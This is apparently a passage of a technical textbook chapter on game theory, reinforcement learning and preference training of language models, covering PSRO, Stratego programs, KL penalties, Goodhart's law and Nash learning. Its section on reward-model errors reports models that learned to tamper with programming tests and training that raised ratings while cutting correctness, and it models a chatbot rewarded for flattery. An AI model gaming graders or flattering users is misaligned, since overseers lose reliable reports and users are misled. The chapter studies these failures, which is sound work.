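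In the simplest version, the number of policy steps needed to reduce the final policy's error to ε grows roughly as 1/ε⁵. If training starts from a good policy and takes *K* steps between changes to the multipliers, the exponent falls to 2 + 3/2ᴷ. Halving the error then takes about 11 times as many steps when *K* is 1, and about 7 times as many when *K* is 2. These are upper limits on the number of steps, not measured training times. They apply to policies stored as tables and policies that score actions by a weighted sum of features, but not to deep networks.

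### Growing a population

Double oracle keeps a list of deterministic policies for each side. It finds the equilibrium of the game restricted to these lists, computes each side's best response to the other's equilibrium mixture, and adds any new policies to the lists.

1. Start with site 1 on both lists. The attacker's best response is to attack site 2, which joins the attacker's list.
2. The guard can still use only site 1, so the attacker goes to site 2. The guard's best response is to guard site 2, which joins the guard's list.
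3. With both sites on both lists, the guard protects site 1 75% of the time and the attacker goes there 25% of the time. Neither side can find a better response, so the process stops.

The guard's list never includes the gate. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) apply the same idea to large games, using reinforcement learning to find best responses and simulated matches to estimate payoffs. The designer has to store every policy on the list and a table of how they do against each other. To play the mixture, the agent draws one policy at the start of each game.

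This works well if a few policies are enough, but each addition requires a complete training run. For the guard with 1,000 equally valuable sites, the list would have to grow to 1,000 policies before the guarantee was exact. If training stops early, the mixture is safe against the policies on the attacker's list but may be weak against one that nobody has found yet.

### Results in large games

Researchers long believed that the cycles made plain self-play unreliable in games with hidden information, so they built more elaborate methods to replace it. Rudolph and colleagues tested this belief on five games that are small enough to measure exploitability exactly but have millions of decision situations. The games were a version of Liar's Dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves.

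In a comparison covering 7,000 training runs, none of four specialised methods outperformed three general policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. One of the general methods was PPO, which developers also use to train language models on human preferences. The specialised methods were neural fictitious self-play, PSRO, a regret-based method called ESCHER and a regularised method called R-NaD. PSRO and ESCHER were mostly far behind the general methods, while neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD sometimes came close.

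The general methods needed more entropy regularisation than single-agent training usually does, which may be why earlier researchers had found them weak. But Rudolph and colleagues expected this result and tuned the programs themselves. They also tested only one version of each specialised method and stopped every run after 10 million steps, though longer training might have helped. The experiment is good evidence for trying a well-regularised general method first, but it doesn't show that the specialised methods are inferior in every game.

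Stratego is a much larger test because each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, compared with 1,326 possible starting hands in Texas hold'em. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, a program that used R-NaD in self-play. DeepNash ranked third among expert players on the Gravon games site, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

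*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) goes further with Ataraxos, a program that starts training with strong regularisation and large updates, then reduces both. It doesn't average its past policies. Before each move, it samples possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces, simulates the moves that might follow and adjusts its probabilities. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws.

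The match tested whether the program had weaknesses an opponent could exploit, as well as its average skill, because Niemeijer had three weeks to look for them and knew the program would not adapt to him. Training the program cost a few thousand dollars, and its computing cost was about a five-hundredth of that of the earlier effort. When Sokota and colleagues reduced the regularisation too quickly, the program improved fast at first, then lost most of its randomness and often became easy to exploit.

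The same approach worked in Barrage Stratego, which uses eight pieces a side. *Pipeline PSRO* (2020) reported that existing Barrage programs couldn't beat even intermediate human players. Ataraxos won all four of its 50-game series against three players who had each been world champion twice.

Straka and colleagues used an even simpler method for Generals.io, a strategy game in which players see only the area around their own territory. They trained their agent with an entropy bonus and had it play only against the current version of itself. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

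A policy that does well against people can still be easy to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes tests on Street Fighter in which researchers froze each trained policy and trained a new opponent to beat it. Population training with PSRO made the policies only slightly harder to beat. The new opponents' success rates were 97% and 88% against policies trained with PSRO, compared with 99% against an ordinary single-player policy.

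### Adjusting to the attacks that occur

A policy with the best worst case may be needlessly cautious when attacks are weak or rare. *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains several policies and, after deployment, adjusts how often the agent uses each one. The paper studies simulated robots while an opponent distorts what they sense.

Training treats each possible attacker as a separate objective and looks for non-dominated policies, meaning those for which no mixture of the other policies does at least as well against every attacker. In the guard's game, training would keep the policies of guarding site 1 and guarding site 2 but reject guarding the gate. After deployment, the agent draws one policy for each episode and raises the probability of policies that have earned more reward.

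The table compares average rewards for a set of five policies with the best result from three established defences.

| Simulated robot | No attack: five policies | No attack: best rival | Strongest attack: five policies | Strongest attack: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,652 | 3,616 | 2,896 | 2,579 |
| Walker | 6,319 | 4,178 | 5,803 | 2,722 |
| Half-cheetah | 7,095 | 6,289 | 4,411 | 4,269 |
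| Ant | 5,769 | 5,596 | 4,312 | 3,164 |

The advantage was large for the walker, but for the hopper and the half-cheetah under the strongest attack it was smaller than the usual variation between episodes. A competing method did better on the half-cheetah under one other attack. The agent usually needed at most 800 episodes to identify its best policy for an unfamiliar attacker, and three policies were enough to outperform the competing methods. Training took about twice as long.

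The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. With five policies and 800 episodes, it limits average regret to 20% of the maximum possible reward, and lowering that limit to 2% would take 80,000 episodes. Regret is also measured only against the best of the five policies. Liu and colleagues prove that in some problems with *H* steps, any set of policies that is close to optimal against every attacker must contain at least 2ᴴ policies, which is more than a million for 20 steps.

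### When the opponent adapts to the learner

A more basic objection to regret guarantees is that they compare the learner with a fixed policy facing the same moves by the opponent, even though an adaptive opponent would have moved differently against that policy.

The audit game shows how misleading ordinary regret can be. When the city audits 21% of jobs, the contractor is honest and the city pays 0.21 a job. Never auditing would have cost nothing against an honest contractor, so the auditor's ordinary regret is 0.21 a job, even though the audits are what keep the contractor honest. An algorithm that reduces this regret will cut the audits. Once the rate falls below 20%, the contractor starts cheating and the city's cost rises to more than 8 a job.

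Policy regret instead compares the learner's earnings with what a fixed policy would have earned if the learner had used it from the start and the opponent had responded to it. By this measure, auditing 21% of jobs has almost no regret, while never auditing has a regret of about 9.8 per job.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) gives an algorithm whose total policy regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes. The algorithm keeps each policy for a stretch of episodes so that the opponent has time to respond. The maximum length of a stretch keeps doubling, but the algorithm ends a stretch early if the results contradict its model of the opponent. Arora also proves that no algorithm can improve on square-root growth in general.

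Suppose the contractor estimates the audit rate from the last 20 jobs. An auditor who skips audits for five jobs may see no cheating, because the contractor's estimate still includes older audits. The auditor should therefore keep each rate in place for much longer than 20 jobs and ignore the first 20 results.

The guarantee requires the opponent's memory to be limited or to fade quickly. No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent with unlimited memory, since such an opponent could punish one early mistake forever. The opponent's response must also change smoothly with the learner's policy. A single contractor who switches from honesty to cheating at an audit rate of exactly 20% breaks this condition. A large group of contractors with different costs, or different impressions of that rate, comes closer to meeting it.

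### Choosing a method

| Case | Method to try first | What to deploy | What to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed environment, one reward, no limits | ordinary reinforcement learning | the best deterministic policy | one policy |
| Small zero-sum game with known payoffs | linear program; fictitious play or no-regret learning if that is easier | the program's solution or the average policy | the payoffs, or running totals |
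| Small zero-sum game over several states, with visible moves | minimax-Q | the latest policy | a value for every state and pair of actions |
| Limit on an average cost, unknown probabilities | entropy-regularised or optimistic updates to both the policy and the multiplier | the last policy, after checking the limit | the current policy and multiplier, plus the previous estimates for optimistic steps |
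| Large zero-sum game with a fast simulator | regularised policy-gradient self-play | the last network, or a moving average if it tests better | one or a few networks |
| Zero-sum game in which a few policies are enough | double oracle or PSRO | one policy, drawn afresh for each game | every policy on the list and a payoff table |
| Attacks that vary in strength and don't adapt to the agent | several non-dominated policies with changing weights | one policy, drawn afresh for each episode | the policies and their weights |
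| Opponent who adapts and has a short memory | long trials of each policy, judged by policy regret | the policy that does best once the opponent has responded | results from each trial and a model of the opponent's responses |

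## Language models trained to maximise a reward model

A language model is also a policy. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and an answer is a long series of actions. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model's answers score higher. For mathematics and programming, a program that checks answers can replace the reward model, usually giving 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one.

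If the score were all that mattered, the best policy would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for departing from the reference model, which is the language model from which this training starts. The policy then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all answers of (policy's probability) × ln(policy's probability / reference probability). It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model rarely gives.

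### The best policy under the penalty

The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), then divides by the total, *Z*, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Call this policy *p*. Substituting its formula into the objective shows that any policy scores

β × (ln *Z* − KL(policy, *p*)).

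KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match, so *p* is the only optimum. If the reference model gives every answer the same probability, *p* is a softmax with temperature β.

Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equally often, A scores 0.1 higher than B, and β is 0.02. The policy is then exp(0.1/0.02) = exp(5) ≈ 148 times as likely to give A as B, so it gives A 99.3% of the time. If B scores 0.1 higher instead, A's share falls to 0.7%.

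| A's score minus B's | A's share, β = 0.1 | A's share, β = 0.02 | A's share, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 26.9% | 0.7% | almost 0% |
| −0.01 | 47.5% | 37.8% | almost 0% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 52.5% | 62.2% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 99.3% | almost 100% |

With the penalty, the probability of giving each response changes continuously with the reward gap instead of jumping as it does under the argmax, but it still changes steeply when β is small. Mixing the responses also barely raises the objective. With a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.02, the best policy scores 0.0863, and always giving A scores 0.0861.

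### The Policy Cliff

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, studies how small changes in the reward affect the best policy. Without a penalty or an entropy bonus, the best achievable long-run reward changes by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest change in any single reward, where γ is the discount factor. By Berge's theorem, the set of best actions can still shrink abruptly.

The proof starts with at least two next tokens that tie for best. Xu raises the long-run value of the second token by a small amount ε, leaves the values of the other tied tokens unchanged, and uses the Bellman equation to work backwards to a reward function that would produce these new values. This new reward function differs from the original by at most ε(1 + γ), so with ε = 0.001, a change of less than 0.002 is enough to make the second token the only best choice. A deterministic policy that had picked the first token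 switches to the second, however small ε is. A policy that chooses evenly among the tied tokens also changes abruptly. If four tokens tie, three-quarters of the probability moves to the second token at once.

An entropy bonus removes the jump, as it did for the guard, and Xu proves a limit on how much the policy can then change. With a bonus of temperature α, the share of probability that moves between actions is at most

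(largest change in any reward) / (2α(1 − γ)).

For a single choice, with γ = 0 and α = 0.02, changing each reward by at most 0.001 shifts at most 2.5 percentage points of probability. If two answers are tied, raising one reward by 0.001 and lowering the other by 0.001 nearly reaches this limit, changing the split from 50–50 to about 52.5–47.5. For a long text with γ = 0.99, the limit is 100 times as large, or 250 percentage points. Since probability can't shift by more than 100 points, this limit rules out nothing, and the policy can change very quickly even though it must change continuously.

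Designers can also break ties on purpose. Xu discusses a method by Aggarwal and Welleck that rewards a correct answer but subtracts 0.0003 for each token by which the model's reasoning misses a requested length. The models learned to follow the requested lengths and still solved mathematics problems well.

### The 72-billion-parameter experiments

Xu trained versions of a model with 72 billion parameters on prompts about safety, human values and general tasks, with a separate reward model for each type of prompt. Model-1 and Model-2 had the same training data and differed only in a slight change to the safety reward model. Model-3 used Model-1's reward models, but its training data left out about 200 ambiguous prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Both changes led to large differences in performance on safety and human-values tests that the models had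 not been trained on.

These results are consistent with the theorem but don't test it directly. Xu calls the change to the safety reward model slight but doesn't measure it. A reward model with slightly different training can still score some answers very differently, in which case a large change in behaviour would not be surprising. Removing 200 prompts changes the data as well as the balance of rewards. Each condition has only one trained model, and Xu notes elsewhere that noise in training makes repeated runs differ. The penalty coefficient was just 0.001, so a gap of 0.01 between two answers is enough to make the model choose the higher-scoring one almost every time, and steep but continuous changes could look like jumps.

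Xu acknowledges that the theory still lacks systematic quantitative tests. A better experiment would move from one reward model to the other in small measured steps, train several models at each step, and check whether behaviour changes gradually or all at once.

### Can the objective itself remove variety?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a loss of variety can be the correct solution to the problem developers set. Under the best policy,

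probability of A / probability of B = (reference probability of A / reference probability of B) × exp((reward of A − reward of B)/β).

When β is small, a small difference in reward produces a large difference in probability. If two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was in the reference model. For example, if the reference model gives one correct solution nine times as often as another and both earn the same reward, the ratio stays nine to one for every value of β.

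*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents collapse, because the best policy gives a non-zero probability to every answer that the reference model can give. Both this result and the seemingly opposite one above are correct, because a non-zero probability can be too small to matter. With a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the worse of two answers that are equally likely under the reference model keeps a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so no user will ever see it.

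People often suggest reversing the two models in the KL term, because this "forward" version heavily penalises a policy that neglects an answer the reference model gives. In the example with a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.02, it lowers the better answer's share from 99.3% to 91%. But *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a large enough gap relative to β still puts nearly all the probability on one strategy. If two strategies are equally likely under the reference model, a gap of 50 times β guarantees the better one at least 99%, compared with a gap of 4.6 times β under the ordinary penalty.

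When a checker scores every correct answer 1 and every wrong answer 0, all the correct answers tie. Dymetman shows that as β approaches 0, the best policy approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed. In one of his examples, the reference model gives three correct answers with probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and wrong answers otherwise. In the limit, the best policy gives those three answers with probabilities 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which keeps their relative probabilities the same.

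A real network may not be able to represent that policy exactly, so training may have to settle for an imperfect one. Dymetman compares two such policies. The first is right 93% of the time and keeps the three correct answers in their original proportions. The second is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. From his numbers, the first scores higher when β is above about 0.064, and the second scores higher below that. Reducing β to get more correct answers can therefore favour a much less varied policy.

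GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives. The reference model gives one of the two solutions nine times as often as the other, so adding β × ln 9 (about 0.044 when β is 0.02) to the rarer one's reward makes the best policy give both equally often. In their tests on language models and on models that design molecules, this method increased variety without reducing quality.

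### Where trained models lose variety

These arguments concern the policy that reward training aims for, but actual models often lose much of their variety earlier in training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a language model with copies released from each stage of training. They measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. The table gives each change as a percentage of the original model's diversity.

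| Version | Imitating example answers | Learning from ranked pairs | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its diversity by imitating the written reasoning of just two other models. RL-Zero, which went straight to reinforcement learning, kept nearly all of its diversity but was less accurate. On a set of school mathematics problems, it got 49–61% right on a single attempt, compared with 93% for Think. Reinforcement learning can still narrow answers considerably on some tasks. On the same mathematics problems, the Instruct version lost 37% of the original diversity during reinforcement learning.

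Some of the lost variety consists of wrong answers, and losing those does no harm. On one programming test, only 38% of the drop in variety came from correct answers becoming more alike, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) lists studies that use "diversity" to mean different things. In one of them, training on preferences made programs less varied in wording and structure but increased the variety of working programs, mainly because more programs worked.

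Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from two families of models and found that the answers were already very similar before any reward training. They then fine-tuned a base model on about 1,000 examples, including one that compared time to a sandwich. When they asked it for a metaphor about time, 48% of its answers still compared time to a river, and none used the sandwich. The model began using the sandwich comparison only after the researchers had repeated it five to seven times in the training data.

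A narrow reference model leads to a narrow final policy even when the reward treats all good answers equally, because the penalty keeps those answers in the same proportions as in the reference model. Training on preferences can narrow the policy further. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) cites evidence that penalised preference training amplifies the most common preference, and describes methods that record close comparisons as ties instead of forcing a choice between them.

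### Best-responding to a reward model's errors

The reward model usually doesn't change during this training, so the language model faces a fixed environment, and best-responding is the right way to get a high score. But the score only approximates what the designer wants. The language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, much as the poker programs' best responses exploited a model of an opponent and then did badly against other players.

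Xu reviews two examples. OpenAI trained models on programming tasks with a grader that checked only whether the tests passed. The models learned to tamper with the tests, and attempts to cheat reached nearly 80%. A grader that penalised tampering prevented this. In a study by Wen and colleagues, training on human feedback raised human evaluators' ratings by 9.4 points, while a measure of correctness fell by 1.8.

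The penalty for diverging from the reference model limits this only if the reward model's errors are not too extreme. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that it doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows. Suppose the reference model gives a nonsensical answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 10,000. A policy that gives this answer once in a thousand times raises its average reward by about 10, while its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.006.

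### The geometry of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a post introducing a paper of the same name, explains this with the polytope of occupancy measures. The proxy reward, which the designer can measure, and the true reward, which the designer cares about, each have a direction through this polytope. The angle between the two directions shows how far the rewards disagree.

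Suppose a chatbot gets two kinds of request equally often. On factual questions, it can check its answer or not. When users ask for feedback on their writing, it can flatter them or be frank. The proxy and the true reward both give 2 points for checking, but the proxy adds 1 point for flattery and the true reward subtracts 1. If *x* is how often the chatbot checks and *y* is how often it flatters, the proxy is 2*x* + *y* and the true reward is 2*x* − *y*. The possible policies form a square, and the angle between the two rewards is about 53 degrees.

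| Point in training | *x* | *y* | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Reaches the edge | 1.00 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| End | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

From the centre of the square, training moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, adding two units of checking for each unit of flattery. This direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the true reward fastest, so the true reward rises too. Once the chatbot checks every answer, *x* can't rise further, and only more flattery can raise the proxy, which lowers the true reward. If each unit of flattery added 0.5 to the true reward instead of subtracting 1, both rewards would have kept rising along the edge, so reaching an edge doesn't always do harm.

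The post's remedy is to stop training early. The designer doesn't know the true reward but assumes that its angle to the proxy is below some limit. Training stops when continuing would lower some reward within that limit. Along the edge, the direction of training is about 63 degrees from the proxy. With a limit of 53 degrees, the two angles add up to more than 90, so training stops at the edge with a true reward of 1.25. With a limit of 20 degrees, training could safely continue. Stopping early is cautious, but it misses the best policy here, which is to check everything and never flatter. That policy has a true reward of 2.

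Commenters on the post raise the more basic objection that, in the usual stories about Goodhart's law, the proxy works well at first and then fails completely in new circumstances. For example, when the British offered a reward for dead snakes, people began farming snakes, which the reward's designers had not considered. One of the paper's contributors replies that two rewards can look similar on the behaviour seen so far and still be far apart by the paper's measure. That answers the objection in theory, but it also means a designer can't estimate the angle from familiar examples alone. Another commenter doubts that training a language model follows the steepest path through the polytope.

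### Planning for several possible rewards

A designer who isn't sure of the reward can list several plausible ones and look for the policy with the best worst case. If flattery might be worth +1 or −1, the chatbot should check every answer and never flatter, which guarantees a reward of 2 whichever value is correct. Averaging the two rewards wouldn't work as well, because flattery would then be worth 0. Every amount of it would score the same, and training could produce any of them.

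As with the guard's two sites, the best guarantee may require choosing between answers at random, unless a compromise answer does well enough under every plausible reward. Whether randomising is needed also depends on how the designer describes the uncertainty. A designer who subtracts a safety margin from each answer's score separately is assuming the worst for every answer at once. A deterministic policy can then always achieve the best guarantee, as in the sa-rectangular model.

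The designer can also retrain the reward model on answers that exploit it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* treats this as a game between the reward model and the language model. Retraining can correct errors that the language model has exploited, but people still have to judge the new answers, and the quality of their judgements limits how well the method works.

### Preferences that no score can represent

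Even a reward model with plenty of data and no careless mistakes can fail when people disagree. Suppose 40% of users rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 30% rank them C, A, B. Then 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same arrangement of three groups to show that combining people's choices can produce a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent.

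No score can reproduce this cycle, because A can't score above B, B above C and C above A all at once. Reward models commonly compute the chance that an annotator prefers one answer to another as 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the first answer's score minus the second's. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the best fit gives A a score of about 0.13, B 0 and C about −0.13.

| Comparison | Users who prefer the first | Prediction from the scores |
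|---|---|---|
| A or B | 70% | 53% |
| B or C | 70% | 53% |
| A or C | 40% | 57% |

With β = 0.02 and a reference model that gives all three equally often, a policy trained on these scores gives A 99.9% of the time, although 60% of users prefer C. The order of the scores also depends on how often annotators compare each pair. If they compare A with C more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, the order reverses to C, B, A. The trained policy then switches from nearly always giving A to nearly always giving C, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

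*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that any deterministic target has to break such a cycle somewhere. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's preferences, has a randomised alternative called the maximal lottery. Here it gives A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%. Against A, it wins 0.4 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% + 0.4 × 60% = 50% of comparisons, counting identical answers as half a win. It also wins 50% against B and 50% against C, so no answer beats it on average. Always giving A wins only 40% against C, and always giving B or C wins only 30% against its strongest rival.

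It is less clear how often real preferences form cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) compares them to the pieces in Stratego, where the marshal captures the miner, the miner removes the mine, and the mine destroys the marshal. It suggests that people mostly agree on qualities such as truthfulness, but that their preferences about brevity and style, for example, may form cycles. Its model separates the two kinds of preference.

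### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the reward model's score with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the chance that a person would prefer the first. The aim is to find a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any other policy. The contest between two policies is a symmetric zero-sum game, so the minimax theorem guarantees that such a policy exists if policies can randomise over answers.

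In training, the policy and an opposing policy answer the same prompt, and the preference model's estimate is the reward. The program then makes the policy's answer more or less likely and penalises departures from the reference model. If people can compare answers during training, their choices can replace the preference model's estimates, which avoids that model's errors.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the game has a single equilibrium when the penalty is applied to both sides. For the three groups of users, with β = 0.02 and an even reference model, the equilibrium policy gives A 42% of the time, B 21% and C 37%. Its worst result is still 49.6%. At the same β, the policy trained on scores gave A almost every time.

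The policy that Nash learning produces can also change abruptly. Suppose the first group grows from 40% of users to 49%, and the other two stay equal in size. Without a penalty, the best mixture gives A 49% of the time, B 2% and C 49%. If the group grows to 51%, a majority prefers A to each alternative, so the best policy gives A every time and C's share falls from 49% to 0. The penalty makes this change gradual, though it may still be steep.

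*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) applies the idea without further training. Its method, Best-of-Nash, generates several answers to a prompt, compares them in pairs, and finds the equilibrium of the resulting game. On prompts from the HelpSteer2 dataset, it won 68% of comparisons, four points more than choosing the highest-reward answer. In another comparison with 64 answers per prompt, Best-of-Nash won 29%, drew 43% and lost 28%, while a model fine-tuned by Nash learning won 14%, drew 55% and lost 31%.

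Little of this success depended on randomness. In 73.8% of the sets of 64 answers, one answer beat every other in pairwise comparisons, so the equilibrium was to give that answer. Only the other 26.2% could have required a mixture. Much of the benefit may therefore come from comparing answers directly instead of scoring each one separately.

Training can also fail to settle on the mixture. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that when preferences form a cycle, repeatedly retraining a model while keeping it close to its latest version can make it oscillate, as the guard and the attacker did. Staying closer to a fixed reference model helps. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* instead treats preference training as a game in which one side moves first. If the second side sees the first side's actual answer before replying, the first side gains nothing by mixing. In the example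 with three groups, the first side should give A, which guarantees it 40%.

### When users want consistent answers

A person who asks the same medical or legal question twice may reasonably expect the same advice. Two people in the same position may object if a random draw gives them different answers. A developer could draw once for each user and keep the result, which would preserve the mixture across users while giving each user consistent answers.

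The maximal lottery also gives fewer users their first choice than always giving A does (34% compared with 40%) and more users their last choice (34% compared with 30%). Its advantage is that no alternative can beat it in a vote, which matters if a competitor can study the chatbot and offer an answer that most users prefer to the chatbot's usual one. Without such a competitor, the opponent in Nash learning is imaginary, and the developer may have little reason to guard against it.

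Finding out what each user wants may be better. If the chatbot can tell the three groups apart, by asking or from earlier conversations, it can give everyone their first choice with a deterministic policy, because each group's own ranking contains no cycle.

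## Checking that a policy really randomises

An agent trained to play the right mixture may still fail to play it. The guard should be at site 1 on 75% of nights, in an order that nobody can predict. A designer can check this by counting the guard's choices, looking for patterns in them, and training an opponent to exploit whatever the first two checks missed.

### Counting the choices

If each night is an independent draw, the share of nights at site 1 in a sample of *n* nights has a 95% margin of error of about

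1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / *n*).

A margin of 5 percentage points takes about 290 nights, and a margin of 1 point takes about 7,200.

Guarding site 1 too rarely is worse than guarding it too often by the same amount. If the guard is there only 70% of the time, the attacker can cause an average loss of 0.9 by going there, which is no better for the guard than waiting at the gate every night. At 80%, the worst average loss is only 0.8. A designer who can control the rate only to within 5 points should therefore aim for 77.5%, which keeps the worst average loss to 0.825.

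The designer should also count how often the policy picks each action in each situation that an opponent can recognise. A guard who spends January to September at site 1 and the rest of the year at site 2 may split the year in the right proportions, but an attacker who knows the schedule can predict where he will be. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found a similar problem when six language models played a version of matching pennies. When the two actions had equal prizes, Google's Gemma 4 chose each of them half the time overall, but only because Foster had put each action first in half the prompts. The model picked the action listed first in all 1,440 replies.

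### Looking for patterns

A guard can visit each site with the right frequency and still be predictable. Suppose the guard never spends two nights in a row at site 2, and follows a night at site 1 with a night at site 2 one time in three. The guard still spends 75% of nights at site 1. But after a night at site 2, the attacker knows the guard will be at site 1, and can attack site 2 and cause a loss of 1. After a night at site 1, the attacker can attack site 1 and cause an average loss of 3 × 1/3 = 1. This pattern raises the worst-case loss from 0.75 to 1, the same as if the guard never left site 1.

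To test for such habits, the designer can compare what follows each choice. With independent draws, the guard is at site 1 75% of the time wherever the guard was the night before. The guard switches sites about 37.5% of the time and, over 290 nights, spends two nights running at site 2 about 18 times. The guard with the habit switches 50% of the time and never repeats site 2. For a more general test, the designer can fit a program to predict the next choice from the last several, and check whether it predicts new choices better than the overall frequencies do. The designer should also give the program anything else the opponent can see, such as the day of the week or the result of the last attack.

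Counts that are too regular are another warning sign. Ten tosses of a fair coin give exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time, so an agent that produces exactly five heads in every ten tosses is filling a quota.

A model can reproduce the frequencies of a player's moves while getting the player's strategy wrong. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave language models records of rock-paper-scissors games and asked them to work out each player's strategy and continue the game. The models got 282 strategies wrong, but in 42% of these cases the frequencies of rock, paper and scissors were still almost exactly right.

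### Training an opponent

The third check is to freeze the policy, train an opponent against it and measure the opponent's gain, which estimates the policy's exploitability. The check can reveal patterns that the designer did not think to look for.

The opponent's score should come from rounds it has not trained on. Suppose an opponent looks at 20 tosses of a fair coin, chooses the side that came up more often, and counts its wins on the same 20 tosses. On average, it will appear to win 59% of the time, but it will win only 50% of the next 20 tosses. Foster avoided this problem by using half of each model's replies to choose the opponent's action and the other half to measure its payoff.

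If the opponent gains, the policy has a weakness, but a failure to gain may mean either that the policy is sound or that the opponent is weak. For example, against the guard who never repeats site 2, an opponent that knows only the overall frequencies can cause a loss of only 0.75, while one that remembers the previous night can cause a loss of 1. The designer should therefore train several opponents with different kinds of memory and, where possible, give them the policy's actual probabilities. The designer can also add a known habit to a copy of the policy and check whether the opponents find it.

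People may not be good enough opponents to check whether a policy really randomises. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset in which 411 people made 129,087 choices in rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs with exploitable habits. Against the same programs, the strongest language models won more often than the people did and coped with more complex opponents.

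### How well people randomise

In laboratory games, players' combined choice frequencies are often close to equilibrium, but individual players depart from it. Barry O'Neill's 1987 experiment, a standard test case, recorded 5,250 decisions in a simple card game, and later analyses of its data rejected equilibrium play.

People also respond to their own payoffs when they should respond to their opponent's. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt (2001) had people play a version of matching pennies in which they quadrupled one player's prize for winning with a particular action. In equilibrium, that player should still take the action half the time, because the mixture has to keep the other player indifferent, and the other player's prizes hadn't changed. But 96% of the people in that role took the action with the larger prize.

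Researchers have tested whether professional athletes, who are well practised and have a lot at stake, really randomise. They rarely know the exact payoffs in a match, so they rely on the fact that every option in an equilibrium mixture does equally well. They check whether a player succeeds equally often with each option, and whether past choices predict the next one.

Penalty kicks fit the theory well. Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose (2002) studied 459 kicks in the French and Italian leagues, and Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, studied a larger sample. Both found that players succeeded about equally often with each choice and that their choices were independent over time. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Data*, a set of course slides, give the scoring rates from Palacios-Huerta's 1,417 kicks, reduced to two directions:

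| | Goalkeeper goes left | Goalkeeper goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots left | 58% | 95% |
| Kicker shoots right | 93% | 70% |

In equilibrium, the kicker should shoot left 38% of the time, the goalkeeper should go left 42% of the time, and 80% of kicks should score. Kickers actually shot left 40% of the time, and goalkeepers went left 42% of the time. Penalty takers may find it easier than other athletes to make each choice independently of the last, because they often wait weeks between kicks.

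Mark Walker and John Wooders (2001) studied about 3,000 serves in 10 championship tennis matches. Servers won about equally often whichever side they served to, but they switched sides more often than they would have if they had chosen at random. However, each player hit only about 150 serves per match, and with 75 to each side, a gap of 15 percentage points between a player's two win rates could be chance.

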